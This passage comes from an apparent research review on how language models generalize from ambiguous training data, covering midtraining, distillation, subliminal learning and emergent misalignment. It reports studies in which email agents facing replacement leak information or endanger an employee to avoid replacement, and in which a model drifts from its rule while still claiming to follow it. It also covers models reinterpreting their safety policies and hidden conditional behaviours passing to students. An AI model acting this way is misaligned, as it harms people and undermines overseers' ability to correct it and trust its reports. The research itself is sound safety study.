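D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect, and one network for diagnosing cancer learned to rely on the ink. Every retrained copy of such a network should have the same defect. When the data favor neither rule, the copies can differ. The English transfer set favors neither, because it gives T's rule and T\*'s rule the same loss. If a developer distilled T into ten students with different seeds and only some of them gave warnings in Welsh, that would reveal the underspecification.

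### The same cheese preferences, two different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, built a case in which the fine-tuning examples fit two values equally well, to show what can decide between them. They wrote two model specs, which are documents in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American culture.

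They then took two copies of the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, and trained each on invented documents discussing a different spec. They call this stage model spec midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning. The published collection, *Model Spec Midtraining - Pro-America vs Pro-Affordability*, includes a survey of Llama's cheese preferences and a Monterey Jack review credited to Llama. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

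The two copies expressed different values on subjects unrelated to cheese. The copy with the affordability documents consistently chose cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The other copy more often endorsed pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, Li and colleagues gave some models the documents and ordinary instruction training but no cheese chats. These models generalized less well than those that received both the documents and the chats. The results are averages over four training seeds.

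The control leaves a gap, because documents plus chats would also beat documents alone if their effects simply added up. Suppose the documents alone raised the rate of pro-America answers by 10 percentage points, the chats alone by 5, and the two together by 15. The documents would then have the same effect with or without the chats, and wouldn't have changed what the model learned from the chats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore measured the interaction

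$$I = T_{\text{docs+chats}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{docs}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where each $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value after that training. In the example, $I = 15 - 5 - 10 + 0 = 0$. A positive $I$ means that the documents changed what the chats taught.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, with both values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the interaction was 0.16 for the pro-America value and about zero for affordability. Baines and colleagues used a single seed for each result and had to reconstruct some of the data. The documents can clearly push a model toward a value, but the evidence is mixed on whether they change what it learns from ambiguous examples.

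### Explained rules and agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested a higher-stakes case in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained nothing like this situation, only short conversations in which a model follows its spec. The spec discussed fear of termination and the claim that good ends justify harmful means.

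| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues confirmed the main result. They measured about 67% for the original Qwen2.5 model, 3% for the version Li and colleagues released, and 6% for one they trained themselves. Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning conversations needed. On Qwen2.5, Li and colleagues got comparable results with about 40 times less data. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up with midtraining once there was enough data, and both methods came close to zero harmful actions.

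Kripke pointed out that a speaker can always reinterpret a rule, and Li and colleagues found that models sometimes do this. They wrote three specs that shared five rules. One contained only the rules, one added reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of the same total length as the reasons. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action 20% of the time when trained on the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The wording of a rule therefore affects how often a model departs from its intended meaning. This doesn't answer Kripke, because a skeptic can reinterpret reasons as easily as rules.

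### How little contrary evidence it takes

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly midtraining fixes the choice between generalizations, using an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and by whose turn it is, without mentioning cost. Another described dispatchers who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then trained on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximizing profit meant choosing the same crew. The test used a version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights. When the two rules conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and chose the profitable crew 92% of the time after the profit documents.

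Replacing 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones that favored the opposite rule reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% in one model and profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in the other. The documents had contained 190 million tokens.

This is unsurprising under Bayes' theorem. The 8,028 remaining ambiguous assignments don't change the odds between the two rules, just as English answers don't change the odds between T and T\*. Suppose a follower of either rule picks the crew that rule requires 95% of the time and the other rule's crew 5% of the time. Each contrary assignment then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and 164 of them multiply the odds by $19^{164}$, or about $10^{210}$, which would outweigh any sensible starting odds. The models moved less than an ideal learner would have.

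The charter-trained model also ended up following neither rule exactly. After the contrary assignments, it chose the charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive, although the charter ignores price and the profit rule always requires the cheapest crew. In conversation, it kept describing and endorsing the charter about as often as the model that still followed the charter, so a developer who asked about its rule would not have learned of the change.

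This is encouraging for a developer who worries about T\*. If 2% of the 100,000 prompts were in Welsh, T's answers to those 2,000 would probably influence the student's Welsh behavior more than anything in its earlier training, but the developer would still have to think of including Welsh prompts.

Midtraining helped less with rules that appeared only in the documents. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other two from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without working through cases that used them.

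The later training method also matters. With Gemma-4-26B, charter documents gave a 34% advantage over unrelated documents after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples. After reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones, the advantage was 8%, and the models mostly chose profit.

Other studies have found that the effects of midtraining fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which studied compassion toward animals in Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage from midtraining disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems behaving well or badly. The documents had the expected effect on questions similar to the ones that inspired them. After reasoning training, the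 effect had mostly disappeared on more realistic tests, and the model trained on documents about bad behavior sometimes behaved better. OpenAI left out safety training, so its experiment shows how far the documents' effects generalize on their own, but doesn't test whether the documents determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples.

### One model at three points in its pretraining

Ordinary pretraining, without added documents about intended behavior, can also change how a model extends a pattern, and the change can be abrupt. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). In one test, the prompt lists solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as "8 − 7 = 1", "1 + 1 = 2" and "192 − 189 = 3", followed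 by the unsolved problem 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the sequence of answers gives the next number in it. The solved problems fit both patterns, so they don't determine which one to continue.

OLMo3-32B got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout pretraining. Its accuracy jumped similarly in other tests, including one where it had to judge surprising truths after seeing only true claims that sound true and false claims that sound false.

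Wen and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the jumps. The jumps also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so they didn't come from scoring answers as right or wrong. A single further training step barely changed the model's answers, even with a very high learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the jumps but didn't remove them. They propose that general and shallow methods compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which prevails.

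Wen and colleagues tested part of this by continuing one checkpoint's pretraining on text selected for its earlier effect. The model kept doing arithmetic when trained on text that had encouraged arithmetic, and kept copying when trained on text that had encouraged copying. With randomly chosen text, it kept switching between the two. They call the experiment preliminary because it covers one model and one task.

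The jumps also affect fine-tuning. Training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training code fits "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" equally well. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many OLMo3 checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became measurably more misaligned, and others became slightly safer.

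The difference can matter in practice, as with two later checkpoints taken at 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on a test of graduate-level science and the later one scored 29.8%. After identical general training, the earlier one resisted 53% of attacks in which someone else writes the opening of a harmful answer, and the later one resisted 21%.

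A checkpoint that extends one pattern well may still extend another badly. Checkpoints' results on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43. So a developer who picks a checkpoint because it does well on arithmetic can't assume that it will also carry warnings over into Welsh.

### Random seeds and the map inside a network

Models trained on the same text can also differ by chance. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared runs of Pythia, a family of small open models, that differed only in their seed. They measured the KL divergence between the runs' next-token probabilities, the same quantity that distillation minimizes. The runs became more alike early on, as they learned how common each word is, then diverged when they started to use context, even though every run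 was getting better at predicting text. Runs of the larger models then slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended up about as different as they had begun.

The runs were most alike on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they were less alike after training than before it. If rarity is the cause, students distilled from different starting points might well differ more in Welsh than in English, but Fehlauer and colleagues used only English text.

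Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, traced such differences to what networks store. They pretrained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements never gave a city's coordinates, so each network had to learn its own map. They then fine-tuned the networks to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups, and the fine-tuning examples didn't determine how to handle a mixture.

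Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well. Accuracy on unmixed questions, which had a median of 89%, was also a poor predictor of generalization. Repeating the fine-tuning with the examples in a different order made little difference, except for networks near the borderline.

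To find the cause, Yang and Park changed the maps directly. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied each city's true coordinates to the network throughout training, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Supplying the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 17%. They also trained the internal vectors of two networks that generalized badly to match those of a network that generalized well, which raised accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training the same two networks to match the better network's next-token probabilities on pretraining text brought the outputs closer together but left accuracy at 7%. Nielsen and colleagues had proved that networks with nearly identical outputs can have very different representations, and here the difference affected what a network could learn next.

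The pretraining text mattered as well. Yang and Park pretrained some networks on text that contained no statements relating a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of these networks reached the threshold for generalizing in 30 fine-tuning attempts. Adding the missing statements after pretraining didn't help. A student that learned English and Welsh from entirely separate texts might have a similar problem, although real pretraining text contains translations and mixed-language pages.

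Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on two versions of Pythia with up to 410 million weights. On questions that required combining two facts, copying the internal vectors of a stronger run raised the weakest version's accuracy from 22% to 40%. A control that pulled it toward its own original vectors resulted in 26% accuracy. Nobody knows whether chance matters as much in models thousands of times larger, but Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest it may matter less.

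### Regularities across different models

The results on seeds and checkpoints make generalization look erratic, but Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. The models included Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers in the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, then

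$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ held for all five models and for many training settings. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs in the main analysis, which also covered excessive flattery.

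In a harder test, which predicted models left out of the fit, the median share of variation explained was 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. OLMo-3-7B was an exception on one pair, with a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer could therefore use a trait's rate in the trained subject to estimate roughly how far it will spread. These results do not contradict Wen and colleagues, because Mukherjee and colleagues used finished models, not checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, and a different kind of fine-tuning data.

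Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope, but updating only some layers did change it. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers updated three early layers and 0.37 when they updated three late layers. If $\alpha$ were 0 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 79% of the time after the early updates and 68% after the late ones. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

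Learning schedules, which raise and lower the size of updates during training, also seem to matter little. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules. They found no run that learned the advice as well as the others but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. The network's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answer was afterward, so part of the outcome was already present in the starting model.

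Written descriptions of a trait are poor predictors of how training on it will spread. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models on each of 49 values separately and measured the effects on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, compared with 0.45 for similarity between the models' internal activity when acting on the two values.

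### Which sources of bias have the best evidence

Some experiments isolate a single cause better than others, and the table lists the sources of bias from best to least supported.

| Source of bias | What researchers varied | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about intended behavior | Invented documents before identical fine-tuning | Strong for a large effect in some settings, which two teams found, but the effect is often fragile |
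| Random seed | Starting weights and order of the text | Strong in small models, unknown in the largest |
| Pretraining data | Which groups of facts appear together, and which text comes next | Moderate, from one artificial world and one preliminary experiment |
| Optimizer and training settings | Learning schedules, weight decay, layers updated | Moderate, and mostly for small effects, except for the choice of layers |
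| Architecture | Models of different designs and sizes | Weak, because designs usually differ along with the training text |

The categories overlap. Changing the seed in Yang and Park's experiment also changed the order of the statements, and they found that a network's success depended on the particular combination of starting weights and order. Checkpoints of one model differ both in how much text they have seen and in which text they saw last, so the jumps that Wen and colleagues report are only indirect evidence about data.

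Architecture may matter more than its place in the table suggests. Barman and colleagues' position markers made a network much better at slightly longer sums with no change to the training sums. Size also matters. Wen and colleagues' smaller OLMo3 model often copied patterns throughout pretraining where the larger one sometimes did the arithmetic, and Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on a 4-billion-weight Gemma model. But Falcon Mamba's place on the common line is evidence that models with different designs can generalize in much the same way if their training text is similar.

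### Pretraining and entrenchment

Pretraining works somewhat like Goodman's entrenchment, since a model's record of past predictions can favor one of two hypotheses that fit the examples equally well. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* proposes that if a value is common in the pretraining text, later training only has to teach the model to point to something it already represents in detail. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that patterns of similarity among values had an average correlation of 0.84 across four models from two families, each trained in two ways. Models that learned from broadly similar human text seem to have similar records of past predictions.

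The comparison fails in several places. In Goodman's account, the record belongs to a community and determines which predicate is projected. Yang and Park's 278 networks all learned from the same kind of statements about the same cities, yet some carried the new task over to mixed groups and most did not. A shared record alone therefore doesn't determine what a network will project, because its starting weights and the order of the text also matter.

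Entrenchment is also gradual and hard to lose. People who had made predictions with "green" for centuries would not switch to "grue" for a week and then switch back. But OLMo3-32B switched from arithmetic to copying and back within 40 billion tokens, about 2% of the tokens it had already been trained on. Patterns the model used early in pretraining may have little influence if the most recent text better supports another pattern.

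Goodman also located the record of past projections in language, which people can inspect. Liu and colleagues found a near-zero correlation for written descriptions, which suggests that the words people use for values are a poor guide to what a model groups together. So the fact that English speakers use the word "hedging" for both English and Welsh hedging doesn't show that a student model groups them together.

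The main difference is that a developer can create a record. Li and colleagues wrote documents that gave Llama a history of valuing affordability, and no community had to use the predicate first. In the case of the two teachers, a developer could train one copy of a student on documents that attribute T's warnings to honesty about doubt, and another copy on documents that describe them as a courtesy used only in English. Both copies would then train on the same 100,000 English answers from T. If the cheese result carries over, the first copy would be more likely to give warnings in Welsh.

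## What distilled students do in situations their training data did not cover

T and T\* answer every English prompt identically, so a student of either one answers Welsh prompts according to its own bias alone. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, built real teachers that come close to T\*. They fine-tuned models to refuse prompts that contained certain words or characters and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of the prompts that met the condition. The researchers then distilled these teachers into students of the same model family, some the same size and some smaller, without showing the students any refusals triggered by the condition.

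Some students trained on the text of the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions. Others trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities on those questions or on prompts for number sequences. The table shows refusal rates under the condition that transferred most readily.

| Student | Before distillation | Text, ordinary questions | Probabilities, number prompts | Probabilities, ordinary questions |
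|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |
| Average | 0.75% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

The students trained on text refused about as rarely as they had before distillation. Those trained on probabilities for ordinary questions refused far more often, mostly when the condition held. One Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of the time when the condition held and about 4% of the time when it did not.

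### How a hidden condition can show up in ordinary answers

A teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions can pass on a hidden condition only if the condition has already changed those probabilities a little. In this case it had, probably because the researchers built the most successful condition from words that were common in the transfer data. An ordinary question containing one of those words might have made the teacher slightly more likely to refuse.

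Suppose it raised the probability of a refusal from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 on 500 of the questions. The stored text would then contain no refusals about 61% of the time, since $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$, but the stored probabilities would show a hundredfold increase on every one of those questions.

In the other three conditions, whose components the researchers had not chosen for being common, students trained on probabilities averaged between 21% and 24%, so 57.5% is the most favorable case. The average over all four conditions was 31%. Most of the results also come from a single training seed.

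The near-zero figure for text may not hold everywhere either. Mansurov and colleagues took their most successful design from Giovanni De Muri and colleagues, who had reported in 2025 that such conditions can survive distillation on text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also reports that conditional behavior can pass through unrelated text. The transfer set had only 3,000 examples, and a larger one might have contained enough traces of the condition for a student to learn it.

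The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, which no student reproduced. Mansurov and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgments agreed with a person's in 49 of 50 sampled cases. The teachers' behavior can be described either as saying this sentence under the condition or as refusing under the condition. No student learned the first behavior, but some learned most of the second, presumably because their earlier training had given them many ways to refuse.

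Broader properties passed through text more easily. The researchers fine-tuned other teachers on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and distilled them on the same ordinary questions. The four students' average GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. In a control with Qwen3-0.6B, text from a teacher without the GPQA training did not change the student's score. The evidence is weaker for students trained on number sequences, because the control student also improved and the student of the GPQA-trained teacher scored only 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference of three questions.

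### Opposite attitudes to harm, taught through science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a broad trait under tighter control. They trained two variants of one teacher, Qwen3-32B, on the same 22 scenarios but toward opposite endings. One variant learned to accept harm to people to reach its goal, and the other learned to avoid it. The researchers tested both on decisions in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting variant avoided the harm in 24.9% of cases, the original model in 50.6% and the harm-avoiding variant in 56.3%. The variants' scores on general knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests did not change significantly.

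Both variants then answered questions in science and technology. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer from each version. The transfer sets covered identical questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students had different base models from the teacher, so their earlier training was separate.

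| Student | Taught by harm-avoiding teacher | Taught by original teacher | Taught by harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 45.6% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 28.1% |

These are the rates at which the students avoided harm. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. All of the transfer sets contained correct science answers.

When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the Ministral students kept the same order but differed less, and the Granite students hardly differed. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. On two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the choice of teacher had no consistent effect for either family. The students acquired something close to the attitude taught by the 22 scenarios rather than a general level of caution.

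### The tokens on which teachers diverge

To find what carried the attitude, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partial answer at each position and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. They called a token a *divergence token* if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one. About 2% of tokens were divergence tokens, and many of these were ordinary words. "How", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the other teacher's.

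Retraining the students with the divergence tokens left out of the loss reduced the gap in harm avoidance between the two Qwen2.5-7B students from 27.7 percentage points to 19.6, and between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen positions gave gaps of 27.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.1 for Granite. Compared with those controls, leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite.

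Some of the rest may come from positions where the teachers agree on the most likely token but give it different probabilities, which this test can't detect. When other models paraphrased the answers, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student. Students also picked up the trait when they wrote the answers themselves and the teacher only scored them. In that on-policy version, the gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite.

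Later training made the students less willing to accept harm but did not remove the teacher's influence. After Tang and Yen trained the students to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the student of the original teacher.

### Which rivals survive

English answers never change the odds between T and T\*, but science answers can separate Tang and Yen's two teachers. Suppose that at each divergence token the teacher that wrote the answer gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, while the other teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.5. On average, each such position shifts the log odds toward the true author by

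$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.10.$$

An answer of 300 tokens has about six divergence tokens. After 20 correct science answers, an observer who knew both teachers would typically have odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the true author, even if the teachers agreed exactly on all other tokens.

A transfer set thus rules out more teachers than you would expect from its subject matter. A teacher that was less open about its doubts in every language would probably also word its English answers differently, even those that aren't guesses, and its students would then differ from T's. The teachers it is least likely to rule out are those that differ from T only under a narrow condition, as T\* does.

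Mansurov and colleagues' results show how much the form of the data matters for these narrower rivals. Students trained on text from conditional teachers turned out almost the same as students trained on text from ordinary ones. Students trained on probabilities picked up the conditional behavior of some teachers, especially when the condition shared words with the prompts. If a developer made T\* by giving T further training in Welsh, that training might shift T\*'s English probabilities slightly, and a student trained on those probabilities might learn some of the exception. But English questions share few words with Welsh ones, so the result may be closer to that for the number prompts, where the average was 5%.

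An exact T\* is also easy to build. A program could detect each prompt's language, send Welsh prompts to a model that never warns, and send all others to T. The English probabilities would then be exactly T's, so no student could learn the exception from them.

The students trained on text refused almost nothing under the condition, but this doesn't show how a student treats unfamiliar prompts in general. A student may have handled the prompts under the condition like the ordinary prompts in its transfer set, or as it would have before distillation, and either way it would answer without refusing. With Welsh prompts, these two ways of responding could lead to different answers.

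### Traits passed on through number sequences

Tang and Yen's teachers wrote full sentences, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait could also pass from teacher to student through data with no apparent content. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed every answer that contained anything else. Students trained on the numbers became more likely to name that animal as their favorite. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* and found that it mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model. Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is and what causes it.

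The sharpest challenge comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ alone and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues varied $r$ and found that the effect rose and then fell. A student that learned from a Qwen teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 9% of its answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

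Two other results complicate this conclusion. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students built on Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text. The log probability of the teacher's favorite rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. Even with full fine-tuning, students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model did. This finding may be partly compatible with the earlier conclusion because the two rest on different measures. A gain of 3.42 multiplies a probability by about 30, but an answer that goes from 1 in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000 will still rarely appear in a sample. The results for Llama 3.1 conflict directly. Nief and colleagues found no transfer, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe found that Llama-3.1-8B students of prompted teachers named the target animal almost every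 time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned the training settings for each kind of teacher.

Nief and colleagues also showed that the trait depended heavily on context. Qwen's default system prompt introduces the model by name. When this prompt was present in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers at rank 32. When the researchers removed the prompt for testing, the rate was 12.9%. Most of the effect depended on how the model processed the word "Qwen". A student can therefore learn during training to prefer wolves when addressed as Qwen, even though its teacher's preference had no such condition.

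Students can also move toward a trait related to their teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much each teacher's trait raised the probability of every other trait, and found that this was common. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. Testing only for the teacher's own trait will miss such students. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even neutral data can shift preferences, and that the size of the shift was closely related to how probable the trait was beforehand. Comparing a student only with the same model before training can therefore overstate how much the teacher influenced it.

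There is more agreement that the signal is sparse. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) selected the training tokens that most influenced the student, then removed the divergence tokens from that selection. Training on the remaining selected tokens did not reproduce the effect, although divergence tokens explained less in the OLMo model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a single direction in the network's internal activity, which pushes every answer toward the trait. When researchers couldn't induce a trait by adding such a direction to the teacher, the student didn't acquire that trait either. Each number carries little information about the direction, which may be why most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, a pattern noted in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

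Whether the student displays the trait can depend on its later training. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied the running average of recent weight changes that most training algorithms keep. When Xu copied only this average from a student of an owl-loving teacher into a matched student, the second student's outputs did not change. After more training on unrelated data, its weights and internal activity began to differ, but reproducing the effect on behavior required copying the first student's weights as well. Xu also applied three specially designed kinds of further training to the same stored difference, and the preference for owls fell, stayed level or rose depending on the kind. Two students with identical outputs can therefore change in different ways under the same further training.

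### Why a shared starting point could matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a student might pick up traits from a teacher with the same starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved a small distance to $\theta_0 + \delta$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the outputs for prompt $x$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step, with step size $\eta$, is

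$$\Delta\theta = \eta\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\sum_x \lVert J(x)\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The sum can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. So when a student imitates its teacher's number sequences, each step moves it, if anything, in the direction the teacher changed. If that change gave the teacher a preference for cats, the student may develop a slight preference for them too.

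The formula also applies to T and T\*. Here T is the starting point and $\delta$ is a small change that turns it into T\*. T and T\* give identical outputs on English prompts, so $J(x)\delta$ is zero and the student takes no step toward T\*. If the student has different starting weights, its matrix $J(x)$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Hadley and Gultepe tested the idea that accidental features of the weights link cats to numbers. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. A student without the same accidental features would be unable to pick up the trait from the numbers.

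Other experiments suggest that sharing a base model helps greatly but isn't strictly necessary:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer through numbers between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* taught a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points at letter counting, while a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.
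- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 before training.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the pretraining text and its order, the model's size and its architecture, and found that the effect required none of them to match.

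These results are compatible if models with similar pretraining share some links, but fewer than models with a common base model do. Tang and Yen's student models had different base models and still inherited a strong effect, perhaps because sentences carry meaningful differences between teachers that number sequences lack.

### Students that miss their teacher on familiar inputs

A rival teacher matches T on the whole transfer set by definition, but real students often don't. Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity mainly by how often the student's most likely answer matched the teacher's. In an easy case, with a small network that read handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. When the researchers distilled a larger image network into one with the same architecture, using photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added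 synthetic images to the transfer set.

"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" tests two explanations for why students disagree with their teachers. One is underdetermination, meaning that the training data leave open how the student should behave on other inputs. If that were the main cause, more varied data should have raised agreement substantially, but it helped only a little. The better-supported explanation is that training didn't find weights that fit the data it had. With 50,000 synthetic images added, the student agreed with the teacher on only 95% of the images it had trained on, and when the images were heavily altered during training, it agreed on 60%. In a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement from 79% to 83%.

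Starting weights decided the outcome in one experiment. Stanton and colleagues started the student at

$$\theta_S = \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}},$$

a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor match. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Giving the student the weights from which the teacher had *begun* its training made no difference, with 77.1% agreement on test images against 77.2% from random weights. This seems to contradict the argument for subliminal learning, but that argument requires the teacher to have moved only a short way from the shared start. An image network trained from scratch has moved far, while a chat model told to love cats, or given brief extra training, has barely moved.

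As a control, Stanton and colleagues compared each student with a teacher that had not taught it. The students often agreed with that teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because networks that are good at a task give many of the same answers. High agreement with a teacher is therefore weak evidence that a student learned from it, unless the agreement also covers the teacher's mistakes and habits.

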